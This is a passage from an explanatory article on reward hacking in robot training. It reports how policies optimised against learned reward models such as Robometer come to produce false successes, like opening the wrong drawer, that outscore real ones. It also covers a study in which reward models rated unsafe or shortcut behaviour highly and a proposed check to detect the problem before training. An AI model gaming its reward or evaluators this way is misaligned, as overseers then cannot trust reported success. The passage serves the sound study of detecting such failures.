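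The outcome can be worse when training pushes harder towards the highest scores. If false successes get the highest scores, they start to replace real ones. This happened in two runs of a simplified version of the drawer task, and the success rate fell. Liang and colleagues likewise conclude that the harder training optimises against a reward model, the more accurate that model has to be.

These experiments test the argument's logic, but they didn't involve human raters, and the mistake differed in kind from the one in 2017. A person could have told from the frames which drawer had opened. Robometer detected that the robot was opening a drawer but didn't reliably match the instruction to the right one. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one.

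### Who notices

People do notice many failures that reward models miss. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models with human evaluators who had scored real robots' attempts at tasks from 0 to 100. When ranking pairs of attempts to pick up and place objects, the models matched people 72% to 77% of the time. On tasks with tools, such as erasing a whiteboard, they matched people only 52% to 62% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

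The models tended to give high scores to unsafe or clumsy behaviour and to shortcuts that only superficially completed the task, all of which people rejected. In one video, a robot poured nuts onto a plate, and two of the three models kept raising its score while nuts spilled over the side. In another, from the researchers' own robot, a lid knocked into a bowl that the robot had been told to avoid, and all three scores stayed high.

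Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which contain few failures because researchers usually filter them out. When they showed one of the models real videos of failures before asking for a score, it agreed with people more often and made fewer serious mistakes in the robot's favour.

This is evidence that people are harder to fool than current reward models. But unlike the robot hand in 2017, the robots in these videos had not learned from their evaluators' approval.

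Luo and colleagues propose a check for problems before training begins. Researchers run the original policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and compare the average scores of each group. In their studies, this took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. The check gave the correct prediction in all nine cases, and seven of those predictions were made in advance. Without a simulator, a person can label the videos by hand. That would work for the drawers. For the grasping robot, the person would need a better view than the raters had, or they would label false grasps as successes and the check would not detect the problem.
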